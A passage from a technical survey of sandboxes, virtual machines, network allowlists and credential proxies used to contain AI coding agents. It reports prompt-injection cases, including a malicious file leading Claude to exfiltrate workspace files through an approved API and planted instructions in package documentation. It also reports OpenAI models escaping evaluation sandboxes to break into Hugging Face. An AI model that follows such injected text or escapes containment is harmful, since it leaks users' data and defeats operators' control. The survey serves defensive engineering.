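- AppContainer is the native Windows sandbox, but it suits applications that know beforehand what they will need, while a coding agent may start almost any program.
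- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. Its separate desktop lacks the user's project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.
- Integrity levels rank how far Windows trusts each program and file. Codex could have run at a low level, but the project folder would then have been open to every other low-trust program too.

Wiesen's first version combined older parts of Windows. A restricted token made each write pass two checks, one for the user and one for an identity that Wiesen created for the sandbox. To restrict network access, this version only set options that common tools obey, which Wiesen called "advisory" because a program could ignore them. The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the Windows Firewall blocks one of those accounts from the network. Unlike the first version, it needs administrator rights for setup.

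### What the developers added for agents

Both products reuse bubblewrap, Seatbelt and the kernel's file and process restrictions. Their additions mostly decide what those parts should allow. Path rules keep an agent from editing its own settings, which applies on a small scale the 2016 requirement that an AI should not be able to remove its safety checks. Approval logic determines when to ask for approval, whom to ask and whether a second model may answer. Codex can send requests to a reviewing model, which judges only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Both products also add proxies, although Codex leaves its own off by default.

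Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) also announced an open-source wrapper that applies bubblewrap or Seatbelt and a proxy to any program, and encouraged other companies to adopt it. The wrapper is close to the project Babcock proposed in 2016 to configure off-the-shelf software into boxes automatically. Outsiders can inspect the shared code, which gives it some review that a private sandbox would not get.

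The additions leave gaps that the kernel features can't close. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so a rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the built-in reader. MCP servers, helper programs that give an agent extra tools, run with the user's full access if they are on the same machine. To confine all of these together, the user has to run the whole agent inside Anthropic's wrapper, a container, or a virtual machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* credits another agent, NemoClaw, with avoiding most such gaps by starting the whole agent in a sandbox.

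The Claude Code start-up code that processed a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder also ran outside the sandbox, with the user's full rights. A stricter kernel rule for shell commands therefore wouldn't have helped. Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts before reading those settings. According to the current documentation, a project's own settings also cannot switch off file isolation.

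### Sandlock and very short tasks

Wang and Zheng, who published Sandlock in May 2026, object to containers and microVMs because of how agents work on a developer's computer. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds per command is noticeable. The computer also holds keys and private work, and its owner may not have administrator rights. Fixed rules also fit poorly because nobody knows beforehand what the agent will run. For example, installing packages needs the network, but the tests that follow may not.

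Sandlock has five design goals. It should need no administrator rights and start in under 10 milliseconds. The software that runs the agent should be able to tighten the rules while a command is running. Developers should be able to split a task into stages with different rights, so that the stage that reads private data has no network access. And users should be able to preview changes to files, then keep or discard them.

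Sandlock uses Landlock or seccomp to enforce its fixed rules. For its other rules, a seccomp option pauses the system call and passes it to the supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox. The confined program could change a network address after the check, just as it could change a filename, so the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection for the program. When Sandlock can't apply a rule safely, it refuses the operation. It also refuses to run on Linux kernels older than 6.12, whereas Claude Code by default runs without a sandbox if a required part is missing.

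On an ordinary workstation, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds to start under Sandlock, of which Sandlock added about 5. Docker took roughly 44 times as long. Wang and Zheng also ran Redis, a widely used database, and measured 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within measurement noise. Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed.

The Redis test barely exercised the supervisor, because it used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel mostly enforces alone. In a separate test, sending small messages through the supervisor raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter to an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for each answer from a model.

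Speed is also a weaker reason to choose Sandlock over bubblewrap than over Docker. Wang and Zheng put bubblewrap's start-up time at about 30 milliseconds and that of Docker without administrator rights at about 300. An agent that runs 60 commands a minute would spend 18 seconds of that minute waiting with Docker, 1.8 with bubblewrap and 0.4 with Sandlock. Few users would switch from bubblewrap to save 1.4 seconds a minute. Sandlock's changeable rules, separate stages and reversible file changes are stronger reasons to switch, because bubblewrap lacks them.

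There is less evidence that Sandlock confines programs. It gave the right result in ten checks, such as blocking a forbidden file and allowing a permitted address. These confirm that the rules work in normal use, but none was a serious attempt to break the sandbox. The stages also give only partial protection, because a compromised early stage can still pass misleading data to the next one, even though it can't use rights it never had.

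### Adapting or building

If the 2017 advice against starting from scratch applies to the code that enforces the rules, Sandlock is a mixture of adapting and building. When it blocks a folder through Landlock, the kernel enforces the rule, and Sandlock only has to specify it correctly. When it limits connections to named addresses, the restriction depends on the supervisor, which is part of about 7,000 lines of new code. A mistake there could let a forbidden connection through even if the kernel had no flaw. Claude Code has a similar division, in which the kernel keeps a command off the network and Anthropic's proxy controls which connections it makes for the command.

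For Codex on Windows, the 2017 advice held for enforcement but failed for finished sandboxes. Wiesen tried the existing sandboxes and found none that worked, and InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) calls the result a custom approach. The custom sandbox still needed the operating system's enforcement. Its first version blocked network access without it, which Wiesen found too weak, and the redesign used the Windows Firewall instead. People who adapt sandboxes for agents should probably expect finished products to fit poorly, because they include assumptions about what the confined program will do.

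### Java's sandbox and WebAssembly

A language-level sandbox confines a program through the software that runs it. Babcock and colleagues gave the Java sandbox as their example in 2017. Its central part, the Security Manager, could block sensitive operations such as opening a file. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411*, it was meant to guard against both malicious code from elsewhere and accidental flaws in local code. The first threat receded when Java dropped support for applets, the small programs that web pages once ran in the browser. Mullan and Buckley added in *JEP 486* that people had rarely used the Security Manager on servers and that it took a lot of work to maintain. Java's developers marked it for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24. OpenJDK suggests containers as one alternative.

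Anyone who had built AI containment on the Java sandbox in 2017 would have had to replace it. Researchers should therefore consider whether enough people still use a tool to keep it maintained, as well as its complexity and record of vulnerabilities.

WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled programs, is the main language-level option for agents today. A WebAssembly program starts with no access to files or the network and can call only the functions that its host supplies. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues noted that machine learning packages for Lua and Python had parts written in C, which those languages' own protections don't cover. WebAssembly eases this problem because developers can compile C code to it and confine that code with the rest of the program.

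The drawback of WebAssembly is that somebody has to prepare each program for it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined an agent, IronClaw, that runs tools in WebAssembly when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through an MCP server. *SideKernel* lists one WebAssembly sandbox for agents, Capsule, and notes that it has no interactive command line. WebAssembly therefore suits small tools written for an agent better than it suits an agent that expects to use Git, a compiler and other programs installed on the computer.

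### One kernel under all of it

Namespaces, seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt are all parts of the kernel that the confined program uses, so they share the kernel's flaws. OpenAI's November search showed that Linux still had many.

In principle, seccomp could reduce the amount of exposed kernel code, but agents' sandboxes use it sparingly. Claude Code's optional filter only blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. The Codex filter mainly restricts network access, and the Sandlock filter lets most system calls through to the kernel. Stricter filters would break some of the compilers and package managers that agents need.

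Bubblewrap can even expose more of the kernel, because an ordinary program inside its own user namespace can act as an administrator and reach kernel code that would otherwise be closed to it. Ubuntu has restricted these namespaces by default since version 24.04, so bubblewrap may need an exception. Anthropic's instructions exempt only bubblewrap. OpenAI's instructions also offer a less safe option, a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the computer.

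Sharing the kernel makes a process sandbox weaker than a virtual machine, but how much weaker depends on the sandbox's rules and the attacker. *SideKernel* ranks containers below microVMs for isolation but leaves Seatbelt's rank open, because Seatbelt shares the kernel but can forbid a great deal. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from Sandlock's threat model, and they recommend a microVM instead for running hostile programs from many customers on one machine.

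## Sandboxes with a separate kernel

Userspace kernels, virtual machines and microVMs put a second kernel between a confined program and the host. The program sends its system calls to that second kernel, so it can't escape directly through a flaw in the host's code for those calls. This protection slows the program somewhat and uses some extra memory, by amounts that depend heavily on what the program does.

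### How gVisor answers system calls

gVisor's main part is the Sentry, a program written in Go that does the work of a Linux kernel but runs as an ordinary process. Most of the confined program's instructions still run directly on the processor, and gVisor steps in when the program makes a system call. Suppose an agent's script opens a file in its project folder:

1. The script issues the open call as it would on any Linux computer.
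2. In gVisor's default mode, a seccomp filter stops the host's kernel from carrying out the call. The kernel interrupts the script instead, and a small handler passes the request to the Sentry.
3. The Sentry looks up the filename in its own folder tree and checks the permissions.
4. If the file belongs to the host, the Sentry can get it only through a folder that the operator has exposed. A helper process originally opened all such files. Since 2023, the Sentry has by default opened them itself, within folders that the helper hands over.
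5. The Sentry returns a number that stands for the open file, and the script continues.

The Sentry handles many calls itself, using its own list of processes and its own networking code. The confined program can attack the Sentry directly. If it succeeds, it can then attack the host's kernel through the roughly 70 kinds of call the Sentry is allowed to make. The host's kernel still assigns memory and processor time, so the code that does this is also exposed.

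gVisor's developers wrote the Sentry independently of Linux, so most Linux bugs have no counterpart in it. Go also prevents many of the memory errors that are common in kernels written in C. But the Sentry has bugs of its own, and AWS Labs, which publishes open-source projects from Amazon's cloud business, lists it as a component that operators must trust.

### How a hypervisor separates a virtual machine

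In a virtual machine, the script's open call goes to a complete guest kernel, which runs on the real processor in a special guest mode. Two sets of tables translate memory addresses. The guest kernel fills in the first, which maps the script's addresses to locations in the virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor fills in the second, which maps those locations to the computer's real memory. The guest cannot edit the second set, so it has no address for any host memory that those tables leave out.

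The guest's kernel can handle many system calls alone, but it depends on the host to read from a disk, because the disk is simulated. When it sends a request to the disk, the processor leaves guest mode and gives control to the hypervisor. On Linux, KVM handles some of these requests and passes the rest to an ordinary program such as QEMU or Firecracker. That program reads the data with system calls to the host's kernel and copies it into the guest's memory.

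An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls only the virtual machine. To escape, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the simulated devices or the processor. The devices usually account for most of the code. Agache and colleagues' 2020 paper on Firecracker estimates that QEMU, which simulates the devices, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, while KVM, the hypervisor, has about 120,000.

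Shared hardware can also leak information without any software flaw. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that such leaks depend on two systems sharing low-level parts of a processor, such as its caches. AWS says it never lets two customers' machines share the innermost caches or run on the same core at once. This rule doesn't apply to two experiments that belong to the same customer.

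### What Firecracker leaves out

A traditional QEMU virtual machine emulates a whole PC. According to Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, the emulated parts include a BIOS, a PCI bus, a disk controller, a graphics card and a keyboard, which operating systems of the 1990s expected to find. A program that only runs commands on a server has little use for most of them.

Firecracker drops nearly all simulated hardware. The version that Agache and colleagues described simulated a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, which was used for resets. It was about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Each Firecracker process also runs in its own process sandbox, with separate namespaces and a seccomp filter that allows only 24 system calls. An attacker who broke out through a simulated device would still be inside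 a sandbox much like those of coding agents, but with a far stricter filter.

Firecracker still relies on KVM (AWS, 2018), so having fewer devices does not protect it against flaws in KVM, such as the one Kim disclosed in July 2026. An attacker who exploited such a flaw could bypass both the device code and the outer process sandbox.

### Start-up, memory and slowdowns

The best detailed measurements are several years old. Agache and colleagues compared Firecracker with QEMU in 2020, and Young, Zhu and colleagues compared gVisor with ordinary containers in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019).

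| Measurement | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker start-up | Under 125 milliseconds | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
| Memory on top of the guest's own | About 3 MB for Firecracker, 131 MB for QEMU | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
| Small disk reads per second | About 13,000 in Firecracker, over 340,000 on the bare hardware | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
| Simple system calls in gVisor | 2.2 times as slow | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
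| Large downloads in gVisor | 2.8 times as slow | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
| Opening files from outside the gVisor sandbox | 216 times as slow | Young and colleagues, 2019 |

The memory difference matters most to companies that run many sandboxes on one computer. Not counting the guests' own memory, a thousand QEMU virtual machines would use 131 GB, and a thousand Firecracker virtual machines 3 GB.

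gVisor slows a program only in proportion to how much the program uses the slow operations. A script that spends 5% of its time on simple system calls and the rest on arithmetic takes about 6% longer under gVisor, and one that spends half its time on such calls takes 60% longer. Installing packages, compiling software and searching a large project slow down the most, because they open thousands of small files.

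The file-opening result probably overstates the problem today, since the 2023 change removed the helper process from most of that work. But Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, acknowledge that gVisor still slows some programs that read and write a lot of data. Google and some other companies have changes to the Linux kernel that speed gVisor up considerably, but the standard kernel doesn't include them.

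Firecracker works well for programs that mostly compute, but much less well for disk-heavy ones, such as a busy database. Its start-up time is short enough for an agent that keeps one microVM for a whole session. An agent that ran 60 commands a minute and started a new microVM for each could spend 7.5 seconds of every minute waiting for them to start.

Start-up can also take far longer than the sandbox itself needs. AWS Labs puts the delay at 60 to 90 seconds for the first gVisor sandbox on each computer in its system, probably because the computer has to be ready first. The usual solution is to start a pool of sandboxes in advance. When Google introduced its Agent Sandbox service in 2025, it promised start-up in under a second with such a pool, according to TechInformed.

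### Code execution in claude.ai

When someone uploads a spreadsheet to claude.ai and asks for a chart, the model writes a script, which runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers rather than on the user's computer. The container's files last only for the session, so the next session starts without them, which is a simple form of secure reset.

Anthropic describes the possible damage as minimal, but notes that the same design limits what Claude can do. Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot open files on the user's computer, so people who want it to reorganize a folder need a different product.

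Here Anthropic has much the same problem that cloud companies already had. It needs to protect its servers and keep customers apart, which is what gVisor was built to do. Most of the security work before launch therefore went into configuring the network, controlling how internal services identify themselves to each other, and managing the containers. The slowdowns also matter little, because a script that analyzes one spreadsheet opens few files.

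### Claude Cowork and its virtual machine

Claude Cowork does office work on the user's own files, so Anthropic could not keep everything on its servers. It also didn't want to depend on permission prompts, because most office workers can't judge whether a shell command is safe, though a programmer may be able to. Anthropic therefore chose a virtual machine, whose boundary stays in place whatever the user clicks.

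In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the guest, including the agent loop, which is the program that sends the conversation to the model, receives the model's next command, runs it and returns the output. The guest had its own Linux kernel, and the only user files it could access were those in a chosen workspace folder and Claude's settings folder.

This design had a reliability problem. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent loop didn't start either, and Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now answer the user and help find the fault even when the virtual machine fails.

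Suppose Claude writes a script to rename 300 invoices. The loop receives the script on the host and passes it to the virtual machine, where it runs on the guest's kernel. The script can rename files in the workspace but cannot access the user's other folders. Anthropic thinks moving the loop to the host has minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the script can reach.

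That seems right for the script. But the loop now runs outside the barrier and has to process whatever text comes back from inside, so a mistake in its code could do more damage than before. On the other hand, the loop can now keep its log where the script can't reach it.

The virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two work from outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an agent gained administrator rights inside the guest. The other four depend on that kernel, and Anthropic kept them simple because the outer two provide most of the isolation. None of the six protects the workspace from a script that has permission to change it, so Cowork offers three levels of access to shared folders: read-only, writable without the right to delete, and fully writable. Company administrators can also limit which folders employees may share.

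Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and onto the host. Inside the virtual machine, they had been hard to audit and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed to work with programs on the host, such as databases. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine no longer limits what they can do.

The guest's kernel also prevents company monitoring software from monitoring activity inside Cowork. That software relies on the host's operating system to report which programs start and which files they open, but the guest's kernel starts Cowork's programs without involving the host's kernel. A company could ask for monitoring inside the guest, but an agent that took over the guest's kernel could interfere with the monitor.

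### Tools repackaged for agents in 2026

By June 2026, the large cloud companies had each chosen an existing way to isolate code written by AI. According to InfoQ (2026), Google used gVisor, Microsoft used microVMs based on its Hyper-V hypervisor, Amazon used Firecracker, and Cloudflare used containers, with a lighter option for small programs. Most of the new work that year went into starting, pausing and managing these sandboxes.

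Google built **Agent Substrate** on Kubernetes, its older open-source software for running containers on many computers. Kubernetes groups one or more containers into a pod and is designed for pods that keep running until someone stops them. Google's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026) estimates that an agent can spend 90% to 95% of a session waiting for a model, another service or a person. Leaving its pod running during that time wastes money, but if the pod is shut down, the next start can take more than 20 seconds because the container must fetch the project and install its packages again.

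Agent Substrate separates the session from the computer that runs it:

1. A message arrives for a paused agent, and a proxy holds the message.
2. A controller assigns the agent to a free place in a pool of pods that are already running.
3. The system restores the agent's memory and files from a snapshot, and the agent continues in under half a second.
4. When the agent finishes its turn, the system saves a new snapshot and frees the place for another agent.

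If agents are idle 90% to 95% of the time, one slot could serve at most 10 to 20 of them. *Google Cloud donates three AI projects to CNCF Sandbox* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports Google's claim that the system runs sandboxes at ten times the density of standard container software, which roughly matches this estimate. The design also helps with training and testing, where thousands of short tasks start at once and would otherwise overload the part of Kubernetes that creates pods.

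Agent Substrate still uses gVisor or a microVM as the barrier around the agent's code. Google Cloud describes it as existing sandbox and snapshot technology combined with a new, minimal control system. When Google first released it in May, the company warned that the project was "in VERY early development", according to The Stack's *With Agent Substrate, Google chases a Kubernetes moment for AI agents*. By November, Bradstock (2026) had announced version 1.0 in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*.

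Snapshots make resets harder because they also save any files a script has tampered with and any program it has left running in the background, and the next turn begins with them. An operator who wants a clean start has to discard the snapshot and rebuild the session. Agents also take turns using the places in the pool, so keeping them apart now depends partly on new code that must clear each place and load the right snapshot.

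Google is giving gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also looks after Kubernetes. Google applied on 7 September 2026, and the foundation accepted the project three weeks later at its entry level, called "Sandbox". Ant Group, Modal and Tines have promised to provide long-term maintainers. The project plans to move to voting by organization so that Google can no longer decide alone.

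Perot and Chen, who work on gVisor, expect this to solve a practical problem. They had offered Linux some of the kernel changes that make gVisor faster, but its maintainers rejected them because gVisor belonged entirely to Google. Perot and Chen also consider gVisor's security record equivalent to that of hardware virtualization, and complain that auditors often treat virtualization as a proxy for security. That comparison comes from gVisor's own developers and is based on past flaws, so it gives limited assurance against attackers who are better at finding new ones.

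gVisor now has a drop-in replacement for bubblewrap, the sandboxing tool that Claude Code and Codex use on Linux. In principle, a developer could switch to it and put a second kernel between an agent's commands and the host without redesigning the product. The developer would still have to check that it supports every bubblewrap option the agent uses and that compilers and package managers run fast enough.

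Docker is best known for containers that share the host's kernel, but **Docker Sandboxes** runs coding agents in microVMs, each with its own copy of the Docker service. Agents often need to build and run containers, and the separate copy lets them do so without controlling the host's Docker service. That control would amount to administrator rights on the host.

In September 2026, Docker added a hosted version of its sandboxes. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes microVMs that run on Docker's own servers and that developers control with the same commands they use for microVMs on a laptop. A developer can move a long task to the cloud without learning a second tool. The agent's commands then no longer run on a computer that holds private files, although the project itself must still be sent to the cloud.

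**AWS Nitro Sandboxes.** Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines that run on its Nitro system. AWS describes the Nitro hypervisor as deliberately minimized, with separate cards handling network and storage. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, as saying that the hypervisor only divides the processor and memory between virtual machines. Much of the code that QEMU would run on the host therefore runs on the cards, which are separate computers in the same case.

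Until November 2026, customers could put this boundary around a whole rented machine but not around each container in it. Nitro Sandboxes give a container its own virtual machine and kernel, using part of the memory and processor time the customer already rents. The new virtual machine runs beside the rented one, which avoids nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another), and AWS promises almost the speed of the hardware itself. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, switching it on takes one line of configuration, and AWS charges nothing extra.

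The service has limits that matter to AI developers. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists no direct access to graphics processors and a maximum of five sandboxes per virtual processor, so a machine with 16 virtual processors could hold 80. On computers whose cores run two threads at once, sandboxes get only half the computing power. This is probably because AWS keeps two sandboxes from sharing a core, which would apply its rule against leaks between customers to sandboxes belonging to the same customer as well. That is closer to the isolation between tests that Babcock and colleagues wanted, though such isolation can reduce the computing power available.

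Nitro Sandboxes come in two modes. The isolated mode protects the host and neighbouring programs from a compromised sandbox, which is what containment needs. The confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators, and the sandbox can prove what software it is running before it receives any secrets. Developers could use that proof to check that only approved code has started. But administrators can't inspect a confidential sandbox, so they could have the same trouble monitoring it that company security teams had with Cowork.

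### Choosing, trimming and patching

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found in a test that an off-the-shelf virtual machine was not enough to contain an AI model with strong hacking skills (Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). People choosing a virtual machine therefore need to know which devices it simulates, which hypervisor it uses, what language its exposed code is written in and how quickly its flaws are fixed. An ordinary virtual machine may still be a sensible choice for an assistant whose main risk is carelessness, but not as the only barrier around a hacking test.

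Developers can also combine these tools. For example, gVisor can run inside a rented virtual machine because it needs no hardware virtualization. An attacker would then have to break both the Sentry and the guest's kernel before reaching the hypervisor, and the Sentry and a guest kernel share less code than two Linux kernels would. Both layers would slow the program inside, especially if it does file-heavy work.

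The explanation that Schneier quotes, that the problem is the size of the attack surface and that even harmless features add to it, is a reason to remove features the agent doesn't need. An agent that only runs commands can usually do without a screen, sound, USB devices and a shared clipboard. Firecracker's developers left such features out for everyone, while QEMU's users have to decide what to leave out each time. Products then put some features back, because people want shared folders, fast snapshots and ways to reach other programs. Each of these should be checked against what the agent needs, since a default that suits most customers will often include more than a dangerous test should.

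Patching has become more urgent now that AI models can find old flaws cheaply. Cloud customers depend on their provider, which can protect them all at once by updating the hypervisor. Someone who runs virtual machines on a laptop has to install the updates themselves, and a research group with its own servers has to interrupt its experiments to do so. Snapshots can also delay fixes, because a microVM restored from a three-month-old snapshot still runs the guest kernel from that time, even if the host is fully up to date. Operators should rebuild their snapshots after important fixes.

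Trimming and patching remove known weaknesses and make unknown ones less likely, but OpenAI's models got out of hardened virtual machines too. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, gives stronger assurance and is more practical for smaller hypervisors. Saidi describes AWS's work to verify the Nitro hypervisor this way in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. No other widely used sandbox has come as close to the theoretical grounds that Babcock and colleagues required for heavy containment. But a proof covers only the properties in its specification and assumes that the processor works as described.

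## Network access, software packages and credentials

Even a formally verified hypervisor does not stop a program from sending files over a connection the operator has opened. Opening no connections would be safest, but agents need software packages, code repositories, data and sometimes a link to the model itself, most of which require a network.

### Air gaps in practice

Babcock and colleagues noted in their 2016 slides that a machine with no physical connection has no network attack surface. But they expected people to run all AGI experiments on networked computers "so developers can get work done". They thought the likely compromise would be routers that limit who can send messages to the AGI and where it can send its own. Today's egress allowlists limit outgoing traffic similarly.

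Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, interviewed Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who once audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants. Operators there often use air gaps, meaning they physically disconnect computers from the internet. Khlaaf thinks an environment that can contact a service for downloading packages isn't truly sealed. OpenAI had called such an environment "highly isolated" because its only direct connection was to an internal package service, but Khlaaf also counted what that service could connect to.

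An offline sandbox is practical when the operator knows in advance what a task needs. The operator can then build a system image containing the packages, the project and the data, and start it without network access. This works for a fixed set of programming exercises but less well for an open-ended project, where an agent may discover partway through that it needs a library that isn't installed.

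"No network" also means different things in different products. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists four levels of access for Claude Code sessions that run on Anthropic's servers: None, Trusted, Custom and Full. Even at None, a session can contact Anthropic's API, through which programs send requests to the model, and can reach GitHub through a separate proxy. *Internet Access*, a page in the documentation for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, calls the lowest level "Connections access only" and describes it as the minimum the sandbox requires. Anyone who wants a real air gap has to check what the lowest setting leaves open. Blocking all network access is easier when the model runs elsewhere and only its scripts enter the sandbox, because the software outside can pass scripts in and results out without giving the scripts a network connection.

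### Allowlists and filtering proxies

To enforce an allowlist, the operator typically removes every route out of the sandbox except one to a proxy. To download a file from a website, a script sends the site's name to the proxy, which opens a connection only if the name is on its list. The script and the website then encrypt what they send each other, so the proxy can read the site's name but not the content. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way, and Anthropic tells users to supply their own proxy if they need to inspect encrypted traffic.

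An inspecting proxy decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again for the real website. Programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the website's, and some reject it. Decryption lets the proxy apply finer rules, such as allowing only requests that read data, as Codex's proxy does in limited mode. But the proxy also handles every password and private message in readable form, which makes it a more valuable target.

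Writing an allowlist takes work, so companies supply ready-made ones. Claude Code's Trusted level allows access to package registries, GitHub and cloud companies' developer tools. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes lists grouped by programming language, so a project can allow the sites that serve JavaScript packages and block those for Python. These lists are broad because they must suit many projects. Docker warns that allowing a large domain such as github.com gives agents access to everything on it, including material that strangers have posted, and that agents could use the domain to send data out.

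An allowlist may also not cover every way data can leave, so someone who reviews only the listed domains can miss some of them. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the allowlist does not apply to GitHub traffic or to traffic from connectors, which link the agent to outside services through Anthropic's servers.

### One package installation

An agent in a virtual machine may need a Python package to read a spreadsheet. The operator can allow a direct connection to Python's public package registry or provide an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of packages from public registries. Before July 2026, OpenAI used internal mirrors for its research sandboxes to reduce their direct contact with external networks and make installations more reliable. Installing a package through a typical mirror depends on many components.

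| Step | What happens | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts the package manager and gives it a package name | The name, since a misremembered or planted one brings the wrong software |
| 2 | The package manager contacts the mirror, the only address that the network rules allow | The rules, and the firewall or proxy that applies them |
| 3 | The mirror checks any credential and looks for a stored copy | The mirror's software, which any program in the sandbox can contact |
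| 4 | If there is no copy, the mirror downloads one from the public registry | The registry, and the limits on where the mirror can connect |
| 5 | The mirror stores the package and sends it to the sandbox | The mirror's storage, which also supplies other sandboxes |
| 6 | The package manager compares the file with a checksum, a short code computed from its contents, if the project has recorded one | Whoever recorded the checksum |
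| 7 | The package's code runs | The package's author, or else the sandbox |

The mirror has an internet connection that the sandbox lacks. An attacker who took over the mirror could use that connection and might also be able to alter packages on their way to other sandboxes. The sandbox is therefore still indirectly connected to the internet, and its isolation depends on how secure the mirror is. An operator can disconnect the mirror too, but staff then have to load approved packages onto it in advance, and an agent that needs anything else has to wait for a person or manage without it.

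A checksum confirms that a file matches the one recorded earlier, but the recorded file may itself be harmful. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a harmful package that stayed on Python's public registry for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A mirror that held back new releases for a few days would keep out most packages that the registry removes that quickly, but it would also delay urgent fixes.

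When an agent uses a package, the documentation can be dangerous as well as the code. The documentation may contain instructions aimed at the model, which the model can treat as part of its task. Anthropic points out that the usual precautions, such as fixing the version, verifying signatures and reviewing the source, address harmful code but not harmful text. If the agent follows the harmful instructions, the sandbox can still limit what it does next.

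### Credentials outside the sandbox

A credential is a password, key or token that gives a program the right to use a service. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a deceptive prompt, and Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic's safeguards in the model depend on what the user wants, and the user had given this instruction. Network limits, or a rule blocking access to the credentials file, would have prevented this regardless of who gave the instruction.

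The simplest protection is to hide credentials. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code's local sandbox can list files that sandboxed commands may not read, and environment variables (values that a program inherits when it starts) that Claude Code removes before each command runs. But a command that needs a hidden credential will fail.

A proxy outside the sandbox can avoid this by adding the credential itself. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, access to GitHub works as follows:

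1. The Git program in the virtual machine sends its request with a limited stand-in credential.
2. A proxy outside the virtual machine checks the stand-in and replaces it with the user's real GitHub token.
3. The proxy forwards the request to GitHub and returns the answer.

The real token never enters the virtual machine, so a hostile script can't steal it. The script can still use the token's access through the proxy, so the proxy also restricts what the script can do with the token. A session can upload changes only to its current branch (a separate line of work within the project). Its requests to GitHub's API can reach only the session's repositories.

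Claude Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token that has fewer rights and is valid only for that session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own credentials.

This protection exists only for services that have such a proxy. Claude Code's cloud environments have no dedicated store for other secrets. Anthropic tells users not to put keys in environment variables, because any command in the session could read them.

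Operators also have to decide how many sandboxes share a credential. Many of OpenAI's research sandboxes used the same credential for the package service until the company removed it from new workloads in early July 2026. With separate credentials, an operator can tell which experiment sent a request and can block one experiment without stopping the rest.

### How an approved service leaked files

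Claude Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so Anthropic put the API's address on Cowork's allowlist. Someone outside Anthropic then reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could lead Claude to upload other files from that workspace to a stranger's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address, so the files left even though the virtual machine's isolation didn't fail.

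Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Its engineers now prefer to call it a "capability grant", because each entry lets a program use every function it can reach at that address. For example, the allowlist included the API's address because Claude needed it to work, but programs could also use that address to upload files to any Anthropic account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a request with someone else's key even though the address is correct. It also blocks an option that makes Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its own servers because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other customer.

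Because the new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, a program that gained administrator rights there could probably interfere with it, and checking destinations alone would not stop the upload. The fix should therefore work well against an agent misled by a malicious file, but less well against one that can take over its guest operating system.

The repair is also hard to extend to other companies' services. Anthropic knows what a legitimate request to its own API looks like, but for any other service on the allowlist, the operator has to find out whether it accepts uploads, publishes pages or forwards messages, and for whose accounts. The answers can change, because every allowlist that includes a service's address also allows any feature the service adds later.

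### OpenAI's hardening plan

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation reached the internet through a package service that many sandboxes shared, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI first blocked all outbound network access from its research sandboxes, removed their package service and required every workload to run in a microVM. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

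The longer-term plan, which OpenAI published in August, is designed for the possibility that an attacker could compromise any single workload, service or computer, including through unknown flaws. It has four parts.

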